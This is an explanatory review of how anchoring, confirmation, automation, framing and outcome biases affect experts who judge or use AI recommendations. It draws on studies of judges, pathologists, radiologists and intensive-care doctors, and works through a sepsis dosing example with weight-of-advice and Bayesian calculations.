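# Anchoring and confirmation bias when experts evaluate AI recommendations

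## What do experts do when they judge an AI's recommendation, and what can bias them?

Some AI systems recommend what a professional should do in a particular case, such as which diagnosis to make, which treatment to start or how much of a drug to give. These recommendations come from a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Before a hospital trusts such a system, the developers usually ask experienced doctors whether its recommendations make sense. The doctors' answers depend on the recommendations, but also on what else the doctors can see, what they already believe and how the question is worded. Psychologists have studied such influences for about fifty years, mostly in settings without AI.

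Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so far that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with noradrenaline, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. Months later, a second doctor who never met the patient reviews the file. She sees that the patient had low blood pressure, failing kidneys and a high level of lactate in the blood. She also sees the logged decision, meaning what the doctor in charge actually did, which was to give 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. She sees that the patient died two days later. Her screen also shows a dose of 0.20, labeled "AI recommendation", and she must judge whether it is reasonable.

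She should judge from the patient's data. The other items may also be informative (the doctor at the bedside could see things that aren't in the file), but any of them can also sway her answer for no good reason.

### Using advice and rating the system

Researchers give doctors two different tasks, and often mix them. In the first, the doctor has a patient to treat and the AI's dose is advice. Her final decision is what matters, and if the AI is good, she should move towards its dose. In the second, she rates the recommendation without treating anyone, and her rating becomes evidence about the system. Her opinion is then useful only to the extent that she would have held it without the AI's help.

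Experts' ratings of an AI's answers are a poor guide to how much the experts would gain from using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A panel would probably have rated GPT-4's answers highly, but those ratings would not have shown how little the doctors would gain.

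### Five biases in one file

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in thinking that pushes judgements in a predictable direction. Mistakes can also come from gaps in knowledge, which Sánchez notes contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. For example, a reviewer who misjudges 0.20 may just not know the drug well enough.

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer that someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. If the file shows a dose of 0.10, and the reviewer's own estimate of the right dose is therefore lower than it would have been had the file shown 0.30, the logged dose has anchored her. The AI's dose can do the same. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023), a study of Danish eye doctors who work with an AI screening system, treats AI output as an anchor in this sense.

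Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. It requires a prior belief, whereas anchoring requires only a number. A reviewer convinced that AI systems overdose patients will search the file for signs of an irregular heartbeat, which noradrenaline can provoke, and skim the lactate results, which might support the recommended dose.

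A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by presenting the same content differently. For example, an expert may judge the same dose of 0.20 differently when asked "Is this dose acceptable?" than when asked "Is this dose unsafe?"

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when one would otherwise have judged correctly, which is narrower than trusting machines too much. Suppose the patient's blood pressure is low because of internal bleeding, so the urgent need is blood. A reviewer shows automation bias if she would have spotted the bleeding on her own but approves 0.20 because the system proposed it. Her approval is not automation bias if 0.20 is right or if she would have missed the bleeding anyway.

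Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once you know what happened. The reviewer knows the patient died on 0.10, so 0.10 now seems clearly too low and 0.20 seems wise, though nobody knows what would have happened on 0.20.

In practice these run together. An AI's wrong dose may first anchor the reviewer and then produce automation bias as the result.

### How anchoring might work

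In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, participants spun a wheel of fortune that gave 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Their estimates shifted towards the wheel's number even though they knew where it came from, as Englich (2006) recounts in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court.

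Tversky and Kahneman explained this by insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away in steps until they reach a plausible value. Since there is a range of plausible values, people stop at the edge nearest the anchor. A reviewer who finds anything from 0.12 to 0.22 defensible would stop near 0.12 if she started from 0.10, and near 0.22 if she started from 0.30. Englich points out that this explanation is hard to apply to plausible anchors, which have effects even though they give people no reason to adjust. That matters here because a decent AI system will mostly propose plausible doses.

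Mussweiler and Strack offer a rival account, called selective accessibility. To compare 0.20 with the right dose, the reviewer briefly considers the possibility that 0.20 is right, and this brings to mind facts that fit, such as the lactate and the kidneys. Those facts are still easy to recall when she forms her own estimate. If the screen had shown 0.05, she might have thought of the heart first. On this account, anchoring is closely related to confirmation bias, except that the hypothesis came from outside and she never had to believe it.

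One of the other possible explanations, scale distortion theory, holds that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. If that is right, the number a reviewer gives could change without any change in her medical opinion.

### Estate agents and judges

Anchoring can affect experts even when they make judgements in their own field. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Everyone received the same information apart from the list price. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, an article on a property website, agents who saw a list price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The agents' average valuations differed by $14,550, about 49% of the $30,000 difference in list prices. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring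 index.

Sellers know something about their houses, though, so an agent who gives the list price some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

That defence does not apply to the legal experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), which reports four studies with legal professionals. Two of them used a fictitious file on a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read the file, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. They were told that the demand was random. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give three or nine. Participants in both studies then said whether the demand was too low, too high or right, and passed sentence.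 Those with the higher demand gave longer sentences, although 79% of the dice-rollers said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

The effects were large for such small groups. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) calculate a standardised difference, d, of 0.71 for the 39 judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the 52 junior lawyers. A d of 1 means that the two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart. Experience did not shrink the effect, and according to Englich, experienced judges differed from junior lawyers across these studies only in feeling surer of their equally biased sentences. In an earlier experiment, a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the judges' sentences then differed by almost eight months.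 This is roughly 36% of the gap between the two demands, a ratio called the anchoring index.

### What replications have found since

Classic anchoring, where people compare a number with the quantity they must estimate, has held up in later studies. The public replication register kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists a successful 2014 replication of *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a standard 1995 paper. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment, found an anchoring index of 67% among estate agents.

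In law, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.91 when comparing high with low anchors. The literature showed signs of publication bias, in which studies that find no effect go unpublished, and correcting for it reduced the estimate to 0.62. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people (0.84 against 0.94 before correction), but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that expertise does not remove anchoring, but weaker evidence that expertise makes no difference.

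Looser forms of the effect have replicated poorly. Some early work suggested that a number merely present in the surroundings could shift an estimate, but the register's page on *Incidental environmental anchors* lists two failed replications, one of which found a d of 0.04 where the original found 0.30. A number printed somewhere in the septic patient's file is therefore probably harmless if the reviewer has no reason to compare it with the dose, but this doesn't apply to the 0.20 she has to judge.

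The anchoring effect is better established than the explanations for it. Harris and colleagues, whose 2019 paper has an entry in FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, repeatedly failed to reproduce a key result of selective accessibility. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider that account refuted, and in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* they tested the older one, which holds that people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon. If that were true, hurrying people should make anchoring worse, but it did not in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. One weakness of the test is that in the first study, on river lengths, participants with a time limit answered about twice as fast as the others but did not report feeling more pressed. Anchoring was very strong for the river lengths, but it vanished or became inconsistent when participants answered on a visual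 scale or chose between two options. Whether it appears may therefore depend on the answer format, which is relevant to the design of rating sheets. Because there is no settled theory of why anchoring happens, a remedy derived from one of the theories needs its own test.

### Weight of advice

To measure how far advice moves a person, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

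weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A doctor estimates a patient's risk of dying at 40%, sees that the AI's estimate is 60%, and revises hers to 50%. The weight she gave the AI's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's.

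Whether 0.5 is too much depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate weight for the AI is the doctor's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the doctor's, the weight is 0.8, and a doctor who moves only halfway is underusing the system. Bach and colleagues cite an argument by Lieder and colleagues that anchoring reflects a rational use of limited time and mental effort. A doctor with sixty files to read may do well to start from an AI estimate that is usually about right.

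In the rating task, the same weight biases the reviewer's rating in the AI's favor. If she gives the advice a weight w, the gap between her final view and the AI's dose is (1 − w) times the original gap. Suppose she would have chosen 0.12 for the septic patient unaided. After seeing the AI's 0.20 and giving it a weight of 0.5, she thinks 0.16 is right. Her disagreement with the AI has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.04, so the AI looks twice as close to expert opinion as it was, because its recommendation influenced her.

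### Why the experimenter has to randomise

A single judgement can't show whether an expert was biased. Judges who read the same shoplifting file in Englich's research gave anything from acquittal to fifteen months, so if a judge passes a sentence of eight months after a demand of nine, we can't tell whether the demand influenced it. The effect shows only in averages, which can mislead when the groups being compared differ in other ways. If reviewers at one hospital see the AI's dose and agree with it 70% of the time, while reviewers at another write down their own dose first and match the AI's 50% of the time, seeing the dose may have swayed the first group. But the first hospital may also have had easier cases, or its doctors may have trained under the people who built the system. High agreement could also mean that the doctors and the AI both responded correctly to the same low blood pressure.

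If reviewers are randomly assigned what they see, other differences between the groups even out on average, which isolates the effect of what the experimenter varied. A study of anchoring would vary the logged dose shown to reviewers, a study of hindsight would vary whether the file reveals the death, and a study of framing would vary the wording of the question. A study of automation bias also needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, and a group that judges those cases without the AI's advice.

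Randomising the number that experts see can show that it influenced them, but researchers need more evidence to call that influence a bias. In the sentencing study, the dice had no bearing on the crime, so any shift in the lawyers' judgments towards the number rolled was an error. An AI's recommended dose may well be informative, so a doctor could be right to move towards it. To call her shift a bias, researchers have to show that she moved further than the system's accuracy justified, or that she moved just as readily when the recommended dose was wrong.

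Such studies need many experts. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. The effect size in the dice study was 0.80, which would require 25 people per group. Bystranowski and colleagues give a corrected average of 0.40 for legal studies comparing an anchor with no anchor. Detecting an effect of that size would require 100 people per group, and few research teams can recruit 200 intensive-care doctors.

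## How do earlier decisions shape the judgement?

When a reviewer rates the AI's dose of 0.20 for the septic patient, the doctor at the bedside has already given 0.10 and the patient has died. The reviewer may also know what other doctors usually give, and she may have settled on her own dose before seeing the AI's. Each of these can change what she thinks of the AI's dose. However, most experiments on such influences had people treat patients on paper or review a colleague's care, so applying the results to ratings of an AI system requires some inference.

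### The expert's own first answer

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave written cases to mental-health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess patients. The participants made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system for triage (sorting patients by the care they need). They trusted the recommendation more and were more willing to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their view.

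The finding on acceptance is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. A psychologist who ignored the AI would also "accept" every recommendation that matched her diagnosis and reject the rest. The higher trust ratings are harder to explain this way.

An experiment with lay people has a similar problem. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose one of three diagnoses for each of eight written cases. After each choice, they received a scripted "AI" recommendation that confirmed or contradicted it. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and in 1.2% after a confirmation. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but people have little reason to change an answer that the AI has just endorsed. If anything, they weren't very attached to their first answers, since they gave way to an unfamiliar system almost half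 the time when it contradicted them.

Doctors also change their decisions to follow AI advice, and how often they do so depends on what the AI recommends. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 420 American primary-care doctors about an imaginary patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD. The doctors said whether they would prescribe or refer, saw the advice of a fictional AI tool, and decided again. When the AI recommended treatment, 66.7% of those who at first would have done nothing changed their minds, but when it advised against treatment, only 21.6% of those who at first favoured it did. Confirmation bias alone doesn't predict that gap. The paper suggests that doctors may worry about legal liability if they decline a treatment that an AI has recommended.

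In the survey, two-thirds of the doctors whom the AI had contradicted by recommending treatment changed their decision, but only about 27% of the group said that they would have decided differently without it. Asking members of a review panel whether the AI influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out. Some changes come simply from looking at a case twice, since 18% of the doctors who had decided against treatment changed their minds even though the AI agreed with them. The sample may be unusual, because few of the doctors approached took part. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, whose 420 participants came from a random sample of 10,000.

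Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, ran a more detailed test with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a routine task on which pathologists often disagree. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimates in view. The AI was a real image-recognition model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

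Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases in which the pathologist and the AI had erred in the same direction. For each extra percentage point between the AI's estimate and a pathologist's first one, her final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. This doesn't show bias by itself, because a pathologist who always gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.39 would also leave 61% of every gap. The researchers therefore checked whether the weight changed with the distance. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the pathologist's first one, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and her own had 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. They concluded that pathologists favour advice that confirms their errors.

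This is less convincing because the researchers kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five points. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 60%, and 60% is correct. The analysis excludes her case if she moves all the way to 60% but includes it if she moves only to 40%. Among distant recommendations, the filter therefore removes some of the cases in which pathologists followed the AI most closely, which could make the AI seem less influential even if the pathologists had no bias. This can't happen with close recommendations, because the researchers counted those only if the AI was also wrong by more than five points. A simpler measure, close to the weight of advice, averaged 0.55 for close recommendations and 0.49 for distant ones, and the researchers reported no significance test for that difference. No group made the second estimate without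 the AI, so some of the change between estimates may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

The pathologists assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the share of the distance that remained fell from 65% to 56%, which Rosbach and colleagues describe as weaker confirmation bias. But they also found that pathologists under time pressure relied on the AI more in general, which would produce the same drop.

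Rosbach and colleagues use the term false confirmation, taken from a study by Rosenbacke, for the danger that an AI will agree with an expert's mistake and the mistake will go uncorrected. In the pathology experiment, participants who had started with a wrong estimate rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the AI was wrong in the same way and its estimate was close to theirs, and at 3.24 when its estimate was far from theirs. Rosenbacke studied doctors assessing the risk of recurring ear infections. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of these doctors revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in that study.

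False confirmation does harm whether or not the expert is biased. A doctor has good reason to feel surer when a second opinion matches her own, but she can't tell from the agreement that both opinions are wrong.

### What other doctors did

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied almost exactly the decision in the sepsis example. They had 86 intensive-care doctors choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients drawn from real hospital records. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a 2018 system trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis.

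Each doctor saw some patients with the file alone. For other patients, the doctor also saw a chart of the doses that doctors had given in similar cases, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a short explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

| What doctors saw besides the file | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
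|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| The AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A shift of 0.05 is large. It is half the dose that the bedside doctor gave in the example.

These results do not show that doctors listen to AI and ignore each other. The shifts are absolute, so a difference in either direction counts as positive. Two groups of doctors who saw identical files would therefore also show some shift by chance, which is why a figure of 70 ml can be indistinguishable from no effect. Other doctors' doses were also probably close to what the participants would have given anyway, which leaves little room for movement. In addition, the chart showed a spread of doses, whereas the AI proposed one number. Nagendran and colleagues caution that the two conditions are not directly comparable because their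 doses differed in size.

The logged dose in a patient's file is one number from one colleague, so it is more like the AI's dose in form than like the chart. The experiments with list prices and prosecutors' demands suggest that such a number would influence a reviewer's judgement, but Nagendran and colleagues did not test a logged dose. They also could not tell whether the shifts they found were improvements, because doctors don't agree on the best doses for sepsis.

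In their results, prescriptions varied more from doctor to doctor when the AI recommended a higher dose than doctors would otherwise have given, and less when it recommended a lower one. A panel that has seen the AI's doses may therefore look more divided or more united than it would have without them.

### How the case turned out

The file also shows how the patient fared, which can affect the judgement more than anything the other doctors did. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which patients were harmed under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Each anaesthetist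 saw only one version of a case.

Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Psychologists call judging the quality of a decision by its result outcome bias, and it is closely related to hindsight bias. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), participants judged medical decisions and gambles. They rated the thinking as better when things turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. Those the researchers asked felt that outcomes should not count. An anaesthetist might defend her rating by arguing that a permanent injury is a clue to some lapse the file doesn't mention, but these participants could not use that defence.

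Knowledge of the outcome can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) summarises a talk by Cheney about pairs of reviewers who independently judged the same files. Their agreement was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but only slight when it was temporary. Knowing that an injury was permanent may have pushed both reviewers towards condemning the care, which would explain part of their agreement.

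When the reviewer evaluates an AI's recommendation, the outcome of the logged decision affects her view of the alternative. The septic patient's death makes 0.20 look wise, but the same reviewer might well call 0.20 excessive if the patient had recovered. Developers who mostly show a panel cases that ended badly could make almost any departure from practice look wise. The same bias may affect experts who estimate what an untried treatment would have done. PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, advises concealing the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes, and notes that even radiologists read chest X-rays differently once they know what happened to the patient.

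### When it is rational to favour agreement

Outcome bias is hard to defend, but a preference for advice that agrees with you is often just good sense. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases that have two possible answers. She starts using an AI that is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), and its errors are independent of hers. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. With a good AI that happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of cases, and with a poor one in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the AI is good:

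after one agreement: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56) = 0.57

after one disagreement: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) = 0.37

An unbiased doctor who began at 0.50 should trust the AI more when it agrees with her. How much more depends on her own accuracy.

| How often the doctor is right | Chance that the AI is good, after agreement | Chance that the AI is good, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
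| 95% | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The bottom row gives a possible explanation other than bias for one of Bashkirova and Krpan's results. If the participants who claimed more expertise really had it, they were right to be more sceptical of an AI that contradicted them.

The same arithmetic applies to the patient in front of her. Averaged over the two possibilities, the AI is right 75% of the time. The chance that her answer is correct rises from 80% to 92% if the AI agrees with her and falls to 57% if it disagrees. Even then, her answer is more likely to be right than the AI's, so she should accept every recommendation that matches her view and reject every one that doesn't. To an observer, this looks just like stubbornness. If she knew that the AI was a good one, she should switch to its answer when they disagreed, because it would be right in 69% of those cases.

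All this assumes that the doctor and the AI make independent errors, which often makes their agreement look more reassuring than it is. An AI that learned from doctors' decisions may have picked up their mistakes. Suppose its overall accuracy is still 75%, but it is wrong in 60% of the cases she gets wrong. When they agree, they are then wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors are independent. A doctor who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees with her, even if her reasoning is otherwise sound.

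### What would count as bias

A doctor would show a sign of bias if she knew that the AI was right 90% of the time and she was right 80% of the time, but always kept her own answer when they differed. If she wrongly believed that she was right 95% of the time, the problem would be overconfidence, which may need a different remedy. Another sign of bias would be trust in the AI that jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 after it agrees with a doctor once, or that changes as much in doctors who are barely better than chance as in more accurate doctors.

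Changes in confidence are another way to test for bias. In the example, an agreement should raise the doctor's confidence in her answer by 12 points and a disagreement should lower it by 23. Someone who feels surer after an agreement but no less sure after a disagreement is counting only the evidence in their favour. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that participants' confidence rose after the AI confirmed their diagnosis and barely moved after it contradicted them. This resembles that bias, but many of those whom the AI contradicted had switched to its diagnosis, so their second rating was about a different answer. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people bet on their own judgement and could change the bet after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them, and people took account of how strongly a partner agreed but not of how strongly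 a partner disagreed. That is hard to justify, although the advice came from a partner and not from an AI.

To show that experts favour agreement too much, researchers need to know the right answers, how accurate each expert is unaided, and what the experts have learned about the AI's accuracy. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score whether diagnoses were correct, and Ryan and colleagues used an imaginary patient for whom either decision might be defensible. Rosbach and colleagues had correct answers, so they could have calculated how much weight the AI's answer deserved when it was close to the pathologist's and when it was far away. However, they only compared the weights pathologists gave it in the two cases with each other.

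*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports whether clinicians were right when they overruled the AI. Otology professors and trainee doctors diagnosed ear disease from images, saw a real AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They adopted the AI's answer in 395 of those (79%) and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33. The professors rejected the AI's answer at a higher rate than the trainees, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so.

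These clinicians probably overruled the AI too often. Health Education England, in guidance for the British health service, uses the term rejection bias for dismissing an AI's advice without due consideration because it contradicts clinical intuition. It is less clear that this happened here, because the AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 cases where the clinicians held out and were wrong, and they may have thought hard before rejecting its advice. They also gave way four times out of five, so there is little sign of a general refusal to accept contradiction.

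### Why a better system can get worse marks

Even an unbiased panel can underrate a good system. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI is right in 90. They agree in 74 cases and differ in 26, of which the AI is right in 18 and the doctor in 8. The AI's ten-case advantage comes entirely from the disagreements. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) builds on the same point and measures how much an AI's advice helps an expert by looking only at cases where the advice contradicts the expert's judgement.

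If the doctor rates the AI by whether its answers match her own, the good AI scores 74%. A system that copied her answers, mistakes included, would score 100% despite being right in only 80 cases. A system that never made a mistake would score 80%.

Such ratings can still help a panel stop a bad system early. The poor AI from the earlier example would score 56%, so the panel could tell it from the good one. The method fails as the AI becomes better than the people who judge it, because most of the disagreements that lower its score are then the reviewers' errors.

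Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority would be right in about 90% of cases, and a larger panel would do better. But doctors who trained on the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines will share some errors, and a system meant to improve on current practice has to avoid those errors.

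Suppose doctors everywhere start noradrenaline too low in patients like the one who died. The AI's 0.20 would then be an improvement, but a panel of doctors who all learned to start at 0.10 would mark it as a mistake. The more of them the hospital asked, the more certain the verdict would seem. Their ratings would look much the same if 0.20 were dangerous, so the hospital would need evidence from outside the panel to tell the difference, such as what happened to similar patients who received the higher dose.

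## What changes when the expert sees the AI's answer first?

If the reviewer of the septic patient's file reads the AI's recommendation of 0.20 before choosing a dose, nobody can tell what she would have chosen without it. Experimenters address this by collecting judgements of the same cases from people who have and haven't seen an AI's answer, or by deliberately making the answer wrong.

### Pathologists who moved about halfway

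*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI's estimates shifted those of pathologists. The data appear to come from the experiment on confirmation bias described earlier, in which 28 pathology staff estimated percentages of tumour cells first alone and then with an AI. The earlier analysis included only final estimates that were wrong, while this one includes nearly all 560.

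Their measure is a variant of the weight of advice:

distance moved / (distance moved + distance remaining to the AI's estimate)

It averaged 0.51, so a typical pathologist ended up about halfway between her first estimate and the AI's.

This variant ignores the direction of the move, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 50%, and she disregards it but happens to say 25% or 35% the second time. She scores 0.17 if she says 25%, moving away from the AI, and 0.25 if she says 35%, moving towards it, so random variation looks like a weight of about 0.2. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.25 or 0.25, which average to zero.

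The researchers also fitted a regression, which does take account of direction. Apart from a constant, it came out as:

final estimate = 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Even the coefficient of 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence. A pathologist's second estimate would partly resemble the AI's anyway, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. If her errors on the two occasions were unrelated and the AI was as accurate as she was, the AI's coefficient could approach 0.5 even if she never saw its estimate. Real pathologists probably repeat many of their own errors, which would reduce this effect, but no group did the second round without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the 0.44 is due to its influence.

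To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), the pathologist's first estimate was correct, but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate were wrong. In another 29, the AI was right and the pathologist changed from a wrong estimate to a correct one.

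The 7% understates how easily wrong advice misled people, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right. But someone whose first estimate was 24% can cross the clinical threshold by chance. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, and the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when there was no time limit. Around the threshold, however, it seems to have done slightly more harm than good, although a margin of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

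The ten-second countdown raised the average weight from 0.48 to 0.54. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

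More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years' experience (only two people) to over fifteen, and the weight given to the AI's answer was about 0.06 lower with each step up. Participants also moved slightly less toward the AI's answer when they had felt sure of their unaided estimate, and they were surer of their final estimate when they had moved further. The researchers suggest that feeling confident with AI support makes people rely on it more, but relying on the AI could instead make people more confident, because their final estimate is then closer to a second opinion.

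### Advice that was wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
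|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. Experience seems to have protected radiologists somewhat, but the very experienced group had only five people, and even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

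According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway, so not every error under wrong advice is necessarily automation bias. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points, and it wouldn't explain why inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high significantly more than their colleagues did.

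Wrong advice may also change where radiologists look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked their eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the images less. If wrong advice does change where radiologists look, asking a radiologist to reconsider her answer may not be enough, because she may never have looked closely at the cancer.

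Sánchez says the evidence that AI can impair clinicians' performance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. These two experiments are strong evidence that wrong advice can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does in a clinic where the AI is usually right.

### Doctors who did better than their advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 228 American critical-care physicians would simply follow a real AI, in which case poor advice would produce poor decisions. For each patient, the system finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the treatment whose recipients died least often.

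The researchers first ran an off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data gathered while a different policy was in use. Across 6,928 patients, the AI's policy scored better than the logged decisions, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases under three of the four measures of complexity. The researchers then chose six complex cases for the experiment so that the AI's advice would be imperfect.

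Each physician chose treatment plans for four to six of these patients. Each plan combined a decision on fluids with one on vasopressors. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without the AI. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every option, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

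| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than physicians who were shown options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent thought. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

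No format led to significantly better decisions than working unaided, so it remains uncertain whether imperfect advice is better than none. The evidence for a difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid is also weaker than the result for the share of optimal choices suggests (p = 0.002). The researchers had planned to analyse the experts' full seven-point ratings, and on those the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

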